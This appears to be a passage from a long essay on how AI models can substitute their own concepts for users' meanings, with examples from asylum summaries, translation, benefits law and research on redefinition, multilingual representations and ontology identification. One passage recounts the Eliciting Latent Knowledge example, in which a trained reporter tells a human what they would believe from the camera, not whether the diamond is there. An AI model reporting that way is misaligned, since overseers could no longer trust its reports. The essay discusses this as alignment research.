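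Asked about this, YR said he had written the letter in Arabic and translated it with ChatGPT, and that his daughter had compared the two versions to check that they meant the same thing. The judge thought it unfortunate that the man's solicitors had filed the letter without spotting the sentence. He also regretted that YR had not provided a proper witness statement with a signed declaration that it was true.

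The objection was that YR claimed more about the man's political involvement than the man did himself. Nobody argued that the letter deserved less weight because of the AI translation.

Nobody reported a mistranslation either, but one could have mattered a great deal. "Distinguished" can mean high-ranking or merely well regarded. If YR's Arabic word meant "well regarded" and a reader took the English to mean "high-ranking", the translation would have helped create the discrepancy that counted against the evidence. The daughter's comparison was a sensible precaution, and better than back-translation, because she could read what her father had written. But the tribunal learned that ChatGPT had been used only because nobody had deleted the last sentence.

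### Where a restatement goes wrong

Several different faults can produce the same misleading summary. The table applies them to the shopkeeper.

| Fault | Example | What could bring it to light |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant leaves out something the category needs | He never mentions the writing on his door, because he thinks only the threats matter | The interviewer asks whether the men said why they had chosen him |
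| The model leaves out something he said | The summary covers the money but not the writing | Someone compares the summary with the transcript |
| The model fills a gap | He says the men came after a wedding, and the summary says they came in March | The same comparison |
| The caseworker takes the summary for his own words | He later says it was May, and the caseworker thinks he has changed his story | He sees the summary and corrects it |

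A better model would reduce the two faults in the middle, but Johari (2026) doubts that it would remove them. He argues that a language model reconstructs testimony instead of retrieving it, and writes coherent prose even when trauma or an interpreter fragmented the testimony. He treats the 9% in the pilot as inherent in the technology. That goes further than the evidence, since the Home Office never said what the errors were and tested only one fairly old model. But he is right about the danger of coherence, because a smooth summary can hide a gap in the transcript that might have prompted a caseworker to ask another question.

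A summariser cannot restore what the claimant never said. The shopkeeper is in the same position as the shipyard worker who has not yet named his injury. He may think of the writing as just another insult, and he is unlikely to know that his claim under the Convention depends partly on the men's reasons. A good lawyer would ask him about those reasons before the interview.

An Oxford-led randomised study by Bean and colleagues points to a similar problem in medicine. Members of the public described medical scenarios to language models and tried to work out what was wrong. Models given the full scenario directly named the condition far more often than people using the models did. Incomplete descriptions or misunderstood answers could explain the gap. The study tested older models, and current ones may be much better at asking for missing symptoms. The Home Office's summariser cannot ask questions,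 because it is used only after the interview.

When a caseworker mistakes the model's summary for the claimant's own words, the procedure is at fault. As the model becomes more accurate, caseworkers have less reason to check its summaries, so a rare error could become harder to catch.

### The case for these tools

At the end of September 2025, 80,841 people in Britain, in 62,171 cases, were waiting for a first decision on an asylum claim. Waiting prolongs the uncertainty for those who will eventually get protection. Government estimates suggest that the two tools together could save about an hour per case. Across all the waiting cases, that would free roughly 40 full-time caseworkers for a year, and they could spend the time on longer interviews or harder claims.

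AI can also help people who would otherwise have no help. Human intermediaries are expensive, and as Macaulay's consumers found, they turn many people away. YR could give an English tribunal a letter without paying a translator. A model that explained the legal test in the shopkeeper's own language, and asked him what the men had said, could help him at the stage where most claims are lost. A free adviser that told Elifatio what he would have to prove might have helped him too.

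Consistency may be the strongest argument for these tools. The person who decides a claim is not always the one who did the interview, and a tired caseworker on page 40 of a transcript can also miss the writing on the door. Nobody has published how often caseworkers working without AI misread or forget part of an interview. Until someone does, a failure rate of 15% cannot show that claimants are worse off with AI. ORG's lawyers quote a related point from the government's own AI unit, that no tool can beat human work if evaluators treat that work as perfect.

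A model's mistakes are also easier to study than a person's. Testers can run the same hundred transcripts through it, and if they find that it regularly leaves out the attackers' motives, they can correct its instructions for every caseworker at once.

But an undetected fault spreads just as widely. A caseworker who misunderstands claims from a certain region affects only their own cases, while a model with the same weakness affects every caseworker's. ORG's lawyers cite research that found language models are less accurate about cultures that English-language texts describe poorly, and many asylum seekers come from such cultures. Unusual claims are at particular risk. Mather and Yngvesson use *expansion*, the opposite of narrowing, to mean persuading a decision-maker to see a dispute in a way the existing categories did not allow for. A claimant can hardly do this if the summary has already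 fitted their story to a familiar pattern.

These arguments are about equally strong, and they support changing how the tools are used more than banning them. Page references would let a caseworker check the sentence about extortion in seconds. ORG's lawyers also propose sending the claimant the summary before the decision, so that he or his representative can correct it. That would take time, and many claimants would need a translation, which could introduce new errors. But a short delay would be much less of a burden on the shopkeeper than an appeal.

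The European Union has postponed, from August 2026 to December 2027, its requirements for more openness and human oversight of AI that helps assess asylum claims. British officials are free to act sooner. In their 2025 evaluation, they already noted that the designers could revisit the decision to leave out references.

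## Experiments on models whose concepts differ from the user's

An AI model can replace a person's concept with its own even when no court or office is involved. People give instructions in their own concepts, but a system acts on the representation of the world it learned in training. If someone tells a robot to keep the kitchen clean, it has to connect "clean" with something it can detect. Its concept may match the user's on most days but differ when there is a half-finished jigsaw on the table. Researchers first treated this as a theoretical problem and have since run experiments on it, mostly with language models.

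### Translating a goal into a new picture of the world

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that improves its own model of the world. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states that its model distinguishes. Suppose the programmers defined the agent's goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature in terms of moving atoms. If the agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. The agent has to translate the goal into its new ontology before it can pursue it, a situation de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

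His method starts with two complete models, each a list of states with the probable result of every action. A program searches for a map from the old states to the new ones and another map back, and scores both by how well they preserve predictions. Translating a state into the other model, taking a step there and translating back should give the same result as taking the step in the original model. The method ignores the names of the states and compares consequences, much as Šarčević compares legal effects.

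In his test, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares. It then discovers that the corridor has five. Each new square's value is an average of the old squares' values, weighted by the probability that the new square corresponds to each old one. The table also applies his map to a second goal, which he did not test.

| Original goal | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
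|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the second square from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the end carries over because both corridors have an end. The other goal becomes vague because the middle square is a boundary case that the old corridor didn't have. The map gives that square half the value, but the programmer never said whether it should count.

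De Blanc also translated each model into the other and back, a numerical form of back-translation, and nearly recovered the original information. The end squares of the longer corridor came back almost perfectly, but the middle square, the one with no counterpart, came back as itself only 28% of the time.

He called the method ad hoc and said it would not work for large ontologies. The method also needs both models written out state by state, and a trained neural network does not come with such a list.

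*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, examines the problem in trained systems. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show, but the owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there. Developers could train a second component, a "reporter", to answer this question from the system's internal state, using cases where people already know the answer.

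A reporter could pass this training either by translating what the system represents about the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. The two methods give different answers only in cases such as a thief putting a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, when the second kind of reporter would report that the diamond is safe. It has replaced "the diamond is there" with "the diamond looks as if it is there", and no training example would have revealed this.

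*Ontology identification* is the task of finding what in an AI system's representation corresponds to a human concept such as "the diamond is in the vault". It is hardest when the system has learned to predict the world in terms that nobody uses, because it may have no single thing that corresponds to "diamond".

### Inferring what someone wants and what they know

A system can also misread a person by assuming that they share its concepts. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, study this in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program watches what someone does and infers how much they value each outcome. The standard calculation is:

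P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R, T) × P(R)

R is the person's reward function, which gives a value to each outcome. T describes what each action really leads to, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The program asks how likely the observed path would be if the person wanted R and understood the situation perfectly. Rane and colleagues add the person's own simplified picture of the situation, their *construal* C, and infer both together:

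P(R, C | path) ∝ P(path | R, C) × P(R, C)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes she can reach the bakery only by cutting through a building, which is unlocked, though she may not know that. Suppose an observer sees three trips. On one, Alice could reach the bakery by the street and went there. On the other two, she could reach it only through the building and went to the restaurant.

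The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. They are based on the assumptions that 95% of the time Alice goes to the best place she thinks she can reach, and that all four combinations were equally likely beforehand.

| What Alice prefers | Does she know the building is unlocked? | Probability of the three trips | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 0.25% |
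| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 | 90.25% |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 | 4.75% |
| Restaurant | No | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 | 4.75% |

An observer who assumes Alice knows about the building considers only the two "yes" combinations and gives a 5% chance that she prefers the bakery, while one who considers all four combinations gives a 90.5% chance.

Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes with passable "notches" in the walls. When the simulated person understood the notches, both methods worked about equally well. When the person did not understand them and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint method inferred the correct one.

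They also give an upper limit on how much worse an observer could do by ignoring construals:

gap ≤ γ × R<sub>max</sub> ÷ (1 − γ)² × D

R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward, γ is the weight on each later step, and D measures how far the person's picture differs from reality, up to a maximum of 2. They conclude that the risk grows quickly as γ approaches 1. But if γ is 0.9 and the person is completely wrong about one door, the formula limits the error to 180 times the largest reward, even though no two strategies could differ by more than 20 times that reward. So in a case like Alice's, the formula only shows that nothing guarantees a small error. The simulations are better evidence that large errors happen.

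To see whether people reason in this way, Rane and colleagues showed 100 participants the same paths and asked whether each person in them realised they could walk through notches, and which goal that person preferred. In three of the four scenarios, 98% or 99% of participants inferred the preference correctly. In the hard one, where the person missed the notches and usually ended up at the less attractive goal, 70% did. The joint model's answers correlated with participants' answers at 0.97 and the standard model's at 0.76, though each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

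The instructions also told participants that some people might not notice the notches and so might think a goal was unreachable. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this explanation when someone has suggested it. It is weaker evidence that they would think of it themselves, as an official or a model must when interpreting a stranger's story.

A more serious limitation is that the observer has all of Alice's concepts. In Šarčević's terms this is inclusion, because the observer knows everything on Alice's map and one thing more. Joint inference can only find a construal that the programmer has listed as a possibility, so it would not help with a user's concept that the system lacks.

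Rane and colleagues' practical advice is still useful. They warn against assuming that people who do not apply for financial support are uninterested, since they may not know they are eligible. In 2024, Rane and others published *Concept Alignment*, a broader essay on how people and machines might come to share concepts.

### When a user redefines a word

A user who knows that a model may misunderstand a word can define it. If the model sticks to the definition, this fixes the word's meaning for that conversation, much as section 10C fixes the meaning of common law terms in Hong Kong's ordinances.

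Early language models often failed to follow a user's redefinition of a familiar term. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models did worse, one prompt redefined π as 462 and then asked for its first digit. In every series of models, the largest did worse at such tasks than the smallest, and in more than half of the series it did no better than guessing. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reports a similar result for programming. After a Python program had swapped the names of two built-in functions, models tended to write code that used the functions' old names.

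The survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a retest of tasks from the *Inverse Scaling* collection on models trained with up to five times more computation. Performance sometimes fell as models grew and then recovered, perhaps because the largest models learn to ignore a misleading wrong answer.

In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) tested redefinition again on 19 newer models. They redefined 15 constants, such as π and the speed of light, and various units, for example making a minute 100 seconds long. Some prompts gave a constant an absurd value, such as −10 for π, while others replaced it with another constant, such as Planck's constant for π. The questions ranged from "What is π multiplied by 3?" to problems that used the constant without naming it. Stringli and colleagues call an answer *anchored* if it would have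 been right before the redefinition but is wrong after it.

The table gives the number of answers, out of 15, for the hardest questions about constants. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

| Model | Correct with the usual values | Anchored after an absurd value | Anchored after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 70B | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 405B | 11 | 4 | 8 |
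| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 8 | 8 | 11 |

Larger models anchored more, especially after a swap. This may be partly because small models often have not learned the usual answer and so cannot fall back on it. That does not explain the difference between the two larger Llama models, since the 70B version had learned slightly more of the usual answers and still anchored less.

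Some of the hardest questions can also be read another way. One asks for the Earth's surface area after the user has given π a new value. Redefining a symbol doesn't change the Earth's size, so a model that gives the usual area may have understood the user, but Stringli and colleagues count that answer as anchored. On the medium questions, where the redefinition clearly matters, none of the three Llama models gave an anchored answer when the new value was absurd.

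The Mistral results are harder to excuse because the user's meaning was plain from the prompt. When asked for the first digit of a constant that the prompt had just swapped for another, Mistral Large anchored on its own concept 10 times out of 15, and the much smaller Mistral 7B did so five times.

Changing the prompt helped only a little. The best and worst of three prompting styles differed by about 16 percentage points on average, and showing the model worked examples usually helped most. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length before answering made almost no difference. Larger models refused less often. Refusals made up more than half of Llama 8B's completely wrong answers with the simplest prompt, but about 1% of Llama 405B's. The user can at least see from a refusal that the model has not accepted the definition.

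All these models are now old, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already anchored on fewer of the hardest swap questions than its predecessor (six versus nine). The study therefore does not show how often a current model would fail this way.

A model that accepts a definition may also drop it later. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 870 pairs of ordinary words. Their example pair is "mouse" and "letter". The model completed sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". Without a redefinition, it gave the natural word an average probability of 18% and the other word almost none. When it was told to interpret "letter" as "mouse", it gave "mouse" 2% and "letter" 59%.

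The researchers then put one more sentence between the instruction and the question, without saying what it was for.

| Instruction | Sentence added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Letter" means mouse | "The letter eats crumbs" | Almost none |
| "Letter" means mouse | "The mouse eats crumbs" | The model goes back to preferring "mouse" |
| "Mouse" means letter | "The letter eats crumbs" | The model's preference flips from "mouse" to "letter" |
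| "Mouse" means letter | "The mouse eats crumbs" | The model's preference for "mouse" weakens |

The same sentences had little effect when there was no redefinition. Users could easily cause this problem without noticing. A claimant might explain that by "my family" she means the people she lives with, then write two sentences later that her family all live abroad. Goworek and Dubossarsky also cite a 2026 study by Camassa and Shiller, which found that repeated examples contradicting an instruction can lead models to follow the examples instead. A model's scores on standard capability tests did not reliably predict whether it would do this.

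Taking later usage into account is sometimes reasonable. Many statutes say that their definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires", and a person who has defined a word may go back to using it normally. The test also measures which word the model produces, although the instruction is about how to interpret a word. The pattern held in a smaller trial even when the prompt told the model to change only its interpretation, not its own word choice. This suggests the model was partly reacting to which words had appeared together and had not fully learned the definition.

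Incomplete definitions are also a problem, because a model can fill the gap with its own concept. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on false definitions of technical terms, some made by removing part of the true definition. No model noticed the fault in 69 of the definitions, 62 of which had structural faults, such as a missing part. In 78 cases, both "reasoning" models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The researchers think the stronger models knew enough to complete the definition and so did not notice that anything was missing.

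This helps a user who has forgotten to mention something obvious, but it harms a user whose definition is narrower or broader than usual, because the model restores the features she meant to leave out.

### English-like representations in multilingual models

When users write in a language other than English, a model may substitute its own concept for theirs even if they haven't defined any terms. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) examines the internal representations of four open models as they write French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and only the last one has to produce a word. A technique called the *logit lens* applies the final word-choosing step to an earlier layer to see which word its representation is closest to.

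When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the French nouns came out. Grammatical words such as *du* and *le* did not go through English. Schut and colleagues had each model write 720 sentences and counted how often words went through English. In Mandarin, the share was 71% for Gemma-2-27B, 69% for Mixtral-8x22B, 55% for Llama and 41% for Aya-23-35B, which was trained on the widest range of languages.

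They then tested whether these representations affect the output by *steering* the model, which means adding a pattern of numbers to its internal state to push its text towards a topic. Patterns computed from English sentences generally worked better than patterns computed from the language the model was writing in. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone, because it shows that changing an English-based representation changes what the model writes in French or Dutch.

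Neither result shows that the model has replaced a French or Dutch concept with an English one. The logit lens gives only the nearest word, like a dictionary that lists "mortgage" for *hypothèque*, and the representation may contain more than that word conveys. Schut and colleagues found that steering patterns for the same topic were similar across languages but had a part specific to each language. That part could preserve some of the original distinction.

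Boundary cases would be a better test. A Polish claimant's *kolizja* and *wypadek* might both appear as "accident" in the model's middle layers. Asking the model in Polish whether each one involved an injury would show whether it has kept the distinction, which mattered in the English injury case. Schut and colleagues chose common topics such as animals and did not look for concepts that English lacks.

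Their own data shows how easily a near match can replace an exact one. The Dutch example sentence for "animal" uses *huisdier*, which means a pet or domestic animal. The difference hardly matters for steering a model towards the topic of animals, but it would matter in a tenancy agreement.

### Teaching the model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose a kind of neologism for AI in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). A language model stores each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The researchers add a new word with its own embedding, then train only that embedding, using examples of the concept the word should stand for.

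A trained word gets its meaning from examples, not from its parts as *kāwanatanga* does. Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea with one word that controlled the length of the model's answers and another that made them more varied.

In a sequel the same year, they trained new words for concepts such as flattery and asked the model to explain in plain English what each one meant. They then checked each explanation by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and seeing whether the model behaved the same way. This is a better check than back-translation because it compares behaviour as well as wording. Some explanations contained ordinary words that seem to people unrelated to the concept but affected the model as the new word did, so a person reading such an explanation could not have predicted what the model would do.

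The experiments show that the technique can work for concepts that are easy to illustrate and measure. But a claimant with one form to fill in cannot supply a training set for what she means by "carer". Even with many examples, the model could learn a different concept that also fits them all, as the second reporter did with the diamond, so the examples would have to include boundary cases.

### Repairing a concept by dialogue

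Most users can only talk to the model. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) proposes a structure for such conversations. Its opening example is a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". A model may add bright colours and cartoons when the user wanted bold shapes and less text. The user can see that the poster is wrong but has to guess what the model misunderstood, and a prompt such as "make it less childish" may change things that were already fine.

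In this account, a *frame* describes each side's interpretation. It lists the attributes that matter (text, colour), their possible and preferred values, how they depend on each other, any fixed constraints, what to aim for and which attributes matter most. It also includes a broader comparison, such as to a birthday invitation or a museum display. Two people or systems are misaligned if their frames differ in any of these respects. They need to repair the difference only if it affects the task, so they do not have to end up with identical concepts.

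An *alignment game* is a series of moves to find and repair such a difference. Some moves change the information, for example by adding that children will see the poster from across a hallway. Others change how the model reasons, perhaps by suggesting an analogy, or edit the frame directly. Subramonyam and colleagues apply this to a tool that writes quiz questions and often missed what was important in a text:

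1. The system shows what it is using to judge importance, such as how often a name appears.
2. The teacher removes the attributes that should not count.
3. The teacher asks what a student would need to understand to solve a new problem, which brings in causes and explanations.
4. The teacher gives causes more weight, and the system writes new questions.

The same steps would suit someone describing her life to a benefits office. Suppose she says she is her father's carer. The model could show that it interprets "carer" as someone who lives with him and helps him wash and dress. She might reply that she lives nearby, does his shopping and sits with him at night because he wanders. The model could then send the office these facts instead of the word "carer", which the office defines differently.

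Subramonyam and colleagues have argued for this framework but have not tested it. They developed it over more than 200 hours of discussion and applied it to problems reported with three existing systems. They call these applications reinterpretations, and nobody has yet used them to measure whether users get better results or just spend longer talking.

The framework also depends on the system following the frame it shows. Subramonyam and colleagues say that the frame is a working description and may not match the model's internal state. A model could display "causes matter most" and still favour names that appear often. The teacher would discover this only by reading the new questions, and the claimant might never discover it.

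*Constituting What Counts*, a philosophical paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, starts from the view that people and AI systems each build their own picture of what exists, and that neither can simply adopt the other's. It proposes a fixed division of labour in which humans decide which lasting things there are, such as people or objects, and machines infer the events and processes involving them. The paper gives humans this role because they are accountable and have a stake in the situation, regardless of what machines may be able to do.

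This proposal is also argued for but not tested, and several legal cases count against how it divides the work. "Accident", "divorce" and "wilful misconduct" all concern events or conduct. In the Polish example, everyone agreed that there were two cars and a dented bumper, and the difficulty was deciding what kind of event had happened. Under this proposal, the machine would make that judgment. The broader point, that people should be able to hold a model to account for its picture of the world, does not depend on where the line between things and events falls.

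### How far the analogy with law goes

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys work by researchers who want AI developers to borrow directly from law. One strand adapts methods of legal interpretation to help models apply a vague rule in a new situation. A model might consult earlier decisions, as a common-law judge does, or consider the rule's purpose. Kolt and colleagues think law's main advantage is its public legitimacy, and they present law as a minimum standard that other methods would have to supplement.

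These methods rely on material that a user does not provide. A judge interpreting "consideration" can read centuries of cases, but nobody has recorded which situations a particular claimant would call "caring", and no legal code defines her use of the word. Šarčević could fill in her table for the *hypothèque* from legal sources, while a model would have to ask the user for each entry.

If people build their concepts for the task at hand, as Subramonyam and colleagues argue, the user may never have considered whether the weeks when her sister took over should count. Her answer would then partly create the concept it was supposed to reveal. A model could easily influence her answer by mentioning the office's definition first, because she might agree with it for sounding official.

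Conversations with a model also lack a court like the one that corrected the reading in *Laliberté*. A user has more authority than any judge over what she meant, but she can correct the model only if she notices the mistake. Even then, her correction usually helps only her, whereas an appeal court's decision guides later courts.

In other ways a model is better placed than a court. The judges in the Sabena case could not ask the delegates of 1929 what they had meant by *dol*. A model's user can answer a question about a boundary case in a few seconds, before the model writes anything. Such questions could also help fill in the incomplete descriptions that may have misled the models in the Oxford medical study. Researchers can also examine a model's internal representations, which nobody could do with Hobson or the chiefs. So far, though, the logit lens has given them something closer to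 a list of nearest words than a definition.

Kahn and Bartin argued that a court should judge foreign institutions by its own concepts. Their argument does not apply to models, because the concepts a model learned in training have no authority over a claimant or a benefits office. The BGH's approach to mahr suits a model better, because the court starts by understanding the concept on its own terms.

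A model should accept users' definitions, except for terms in the rules its developer set. A user should be free to decide what "family" means in her own story, but not to get help with a weapon by redefining "harmful". Stringli and colleagues point out that a model which readily accepts new definitions is also easier to manipulate. Similarly, the parties to a contract can define "business day" as they like but cannot redefine theft.

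## How a substituted concept can be detected

Users know best what they mean by a term, but they can be wrong about its legal consequences. Some everyday terms both describe a situation and imply something about the law. When people in England say "common-law wife", they are describing a relationship they know better than anyone, but they often have a mistaken belief about its legal consequences. A model that restates the phrase can lose facts about the relationship, repeat the mistake, or correct it without telling the user.

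Suppose Mark and Julie, both over 25, have lived together in Leeds for eight years and have a young daughter. They have never married. Mark owns their £500,000 house outright but has no savings and no will. He has just lost his job, and he asks an AI model to help him claim benefits and explain what would happen to the house if he died. He calls Julie "my common-law wife".

### What the phrase means in England

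England and Wales have no common-law marriage, however long a couple has lived together. In 2018, 46% of people surveyed there believed it existed and only 41% answered correctly, according to the University of Exeter's *46% of us are under the wrong impression…* (2019). Cohabiting couples, who have the most to lose, were no better informed (48% believed it existed), and the figure was 55% in households with children. The survey is old, but the British Ministry of Justice's *A fairer end to relationships* (2026) still relies on it. The ministry's figure is 47%, perhaps because it includes Scotland.

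The belief probably survives partly because some of the law does treat unmarried couples as if they were married. For Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, *Part 1 Universal credit* of the Welfare Reform Act 2012 defines a couple to include two people who are not married to each other but live together "as if they were a married couple". Officials decide whether two people live this way by looking at matters such as their household, money, children and appearance in public, which the Child Poverty Action Group's benefits handbook covers. An older manual for officials, *Chapter 11*, gives the general principle that benefits law should treat married and unmarried couples similarly.

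Mark and Julie therefore have to claim together. The government's online guide, *Universal Credit*, puts the basic monthly allowance at £666.97 for a couple like them and £424.90 for a single person. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit* guidance for couples adds that Julie's income and savings may count even if she is not eligible herself.

Inheritance works differently. If Mark died without a will, the intestacy rules would decide who got the house, and they give priority to a spouse or civil partner. The tax manual page *IHTM12122* gives the fixed sum for a surviving spouse as £322,000 when there are children. The law firm Myerson's *A Nod Towards Inflation* explains that the spouse also gets the personal belongings and half of the rest. If Julie were married to Mark, she would receive £411,000 (£322,000 plus half of the remaining £178,000), and their daughter would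 get £89,000. Their daughter would get the whole £500,000 if Julie were an unmarried partner, because Julie would receive nothing automatically.

Julie could ask a court for "reasonable financial provision", because she had lived with Mark as if they were married for at least two years before he died. But she would be claiming against her own daughter's inheritance, and the Ministry of Justice notes that the child might need separate legal representation.

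The table shows what could happen if the model used the same word for Julie in the benefits claim and in its advice about the house.

| Word | Benefits claim | Advice about the house |
|---|---|---|
| "Wife" | A joint claim, which is right, with a false statement that they are married | Mark reads that Julie would get £411,000 and sees no urgent need for a will |
| "Partner" | A joint claim, which is right | Unclear, because a partner may or may not be a wife |
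| "Cohabitant" | A joint claim, if the official understands that they live as a couple | Julie gets nothing automatically, which is right, but Mark may not realise that "cohabitants" includes her |
| No partner; Mark is "single" | A claim as a single person, which is wrong | Julie gets nothing automatically, which is right |

A model that has learned that common-law marriage is a myth could apply this to everything and arrive at "single". If Mark and Julie both claimed as single people, they would receive £849.80 a month between them, which is £182.83 too much, and the department could ask for the excess back. Correcting the myth can therefore cause as much trouble as believing it. "Living together as a couple, not married" would work for both tasks, but it is a descriptive paraphrase rather than one word.

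The answer about the house may also change. In a consultation that closed on 14 August 2026, the government proposed giving "qualifying cohabitants" the same intestacy rights as spouses, and asked how long a couple should have lived together to qualify. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended five years, or two if the couple had a child living with them. On those terms, Julie would get her £411,000, but the House of Commons Library's *"Common law marriage" and cohabitation* notes that the recommendation has not become law.

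The government's press release, *Millions of unmarried couples to get stronger rights* (2026), promises near the top that bereaved unmarried partners "will have automatic rights to inheritance". Only the notes at the end explain that ministers will settle the policy after the consultation and change the law when parliamentary time allows. A model that relied on the opening could easily tell Mark that Julie is already protected.

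### Translating the phrase back

Suppose Mark's letter has to go to an office in France. A translator could reasonably call Julie his *concubine*, an ordinary French legal term for an unmarried partner. A second translator, who has not seen the English, could reasonably translate *concubine* back as "common-law wife", an equivalent found in bilingual dictionaries. The back-translation would match the original wording, but under French law a *concubine* cannot inherit without a will, while Mark thinks that a common-law wife can.

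Back-translation can miss a substituted concept because it compares the original text with the back-translated one, without checking what the translation means to its reader. If one translator rendered "mortgage" as "piano" and another rendered "piano" back as "mortgage", their work would pass. The check shows that the translators pair words in the same way, but not that the pairs are right.

Richard Brislin, a psychologist who helped make back-translation standard in cross-cultural research, gave much the same warning in 1970. He wrote that translators may share rules for pairing words that are not equivalent, and that a skilled back-translator can make sense of a poor translation and so hide its faults. Both problems seem likely to be worse when one AI model translates in both directions, because it uses the same associations each time and is very good at producing sensible text from a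 bad draft.

The check can also raise false alarms. If the model restates Mark's "common-law wife" as "unmarried partner", a second model asked to put this into everyday English may write "girlfriend". If the model instead writes "wife", the second model will write "wife" too, which is closer in wording to what Mark said even though it is the harmful restatement.

Back-translation is more useful when the translator has merged two concepts from the text. Suppose Mark never divorced his first wife, Karen, and mentions both "my wife, who left in 2015" and "my common-law wife". If the restatement calls each of them his "spouse", the back-translation will use the same word for both, and anyone comparing it with the original will see that a distinction is missing.

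### Comparing a second official text

European Union legislation is equally authentic in every official language, so the EU Court of Justice can compare versions that all have legal force. In *Stauder v City of Ulm* (1969), a German on welfare benefits was entitled to cheap butter under a Community scheme. The German text required a coupon issued in his name, and he objected to revealing his identity to the shopkeeper. Other versions required only an "individualised" coupon, which could identify its holder in some other way. The court compared the four versions that existed at the time and chose the less intrusive meaning, which was enough for the scheme to work.

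In *CILFIT* (1982), the court said that interpreting a Community provision involves comparing its language versions. It added that even if the versions agree, a legal term may mean something different in Community law than in national law. Comparing texts can therefore reveal a difference in wording, but matching texts do not prove that readers in different countries have the same concept in mind.

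The comparison also takes a lot of work, now that there are 24 official languages. In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), the court accepted that a national supreme court does not have to check every version. It must still consider the differences it knows about, especially those the parties have raised. In practice, whether a difference is noticed often depends on somebody having a reason to look. New Zealanders had both texts of the Treaty of Waitangi from 1840, but Ross's comparison of them became famous only in 1972.

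Mark has no second authentic text, because nobody else has written an independent version of what he meant. He could ask several models to restate his message and compare the results. If one wrote "wife" and another "cohabitant", he would at least know to ask about the difference. He would learn much less if they agreed, because models learn from much of the same writing and may share a mistake.

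An official definition is the closest substitute. If the model showed Mark the benefits definition of a couple beside his own words, he could see that it fits him and Julie. This would not work for the intestacy rules, which refer to a "spouse", because someone who believes in common-law marriage would think that means Julie.

### Sorting boundary cases

Another approach is to ask which situations each concept covers. The model, or the people testing it, could do this in four steps:

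1. List the conditions that matter to the official category, such as a wedding or a shared home.
2. Describe situations in which one condition changes and the others stay the same.
3. Ask the user to sort them by his own word, before showing him the official answers.
4. Sort the same situations by the official rules and compare.

The table does this for "common-law wife". Mark's answers are invented, and another user might well answer differently. Some of the situations come from examples in Department for Work and Pensions guidance, which discusses two brothers who share a flat and an estranged married couple who still live in one house.

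| Situation | Would Mark say "common-law wife"? | A couple for Universal Credit? | A spouse under the intestacy rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have lived together for eight years, unmarried, with a child | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, but he never divorced someone else | Yes | Yes | No. The other woman is his spouse |
| They moved in together as a couple a month ago | Not yet | Possibly | No |
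| They are married but estranged, with separate households in one house | No | No | Yes |
| Two brothers share a flat | No | No | No |

Mark's concept matches the benefits category in four of the five situations, and the remaining one is uncertain, so "couple" is a good restatement for his claim. His concept differs from "spouse" in three situations, including his own. In the fourth row, "spouse" applies but his concept doesn't, because a wife who no longer shares her husband's life can still inherit from him.

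The second row is the most useful for the model to raise. People who are still married to someone else may say "common-law wife" because they cannot marry their present partner. If this were true of Mark, Karen would receive the £411,000. The government's proposals would not help Julie either, since they apply only if the person who died was not married. The model could discover this by asking one question about an earlier marriage, but not by finding a better synonym for "common-law wife".

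The order of the steps matters because, like the claimant describing how she cares for her father, Mark might adjust his own answers to fit the official ones. The results also depend on the list, since a tester who doesn't know that an old marriage can still count will not think of the second row.

### How many cases are enough

A developer might prefer to test a model on real conversations drawn at random. Even if experts check 30 restatements and find no substituted concepts, the model could still be making the mistake fairly often.

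If a share p of all restatements is wrong, the chance that n random ones are all correct is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With p at 10% and n at 30, this is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. A clean result would then be unlucky but not impossible. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

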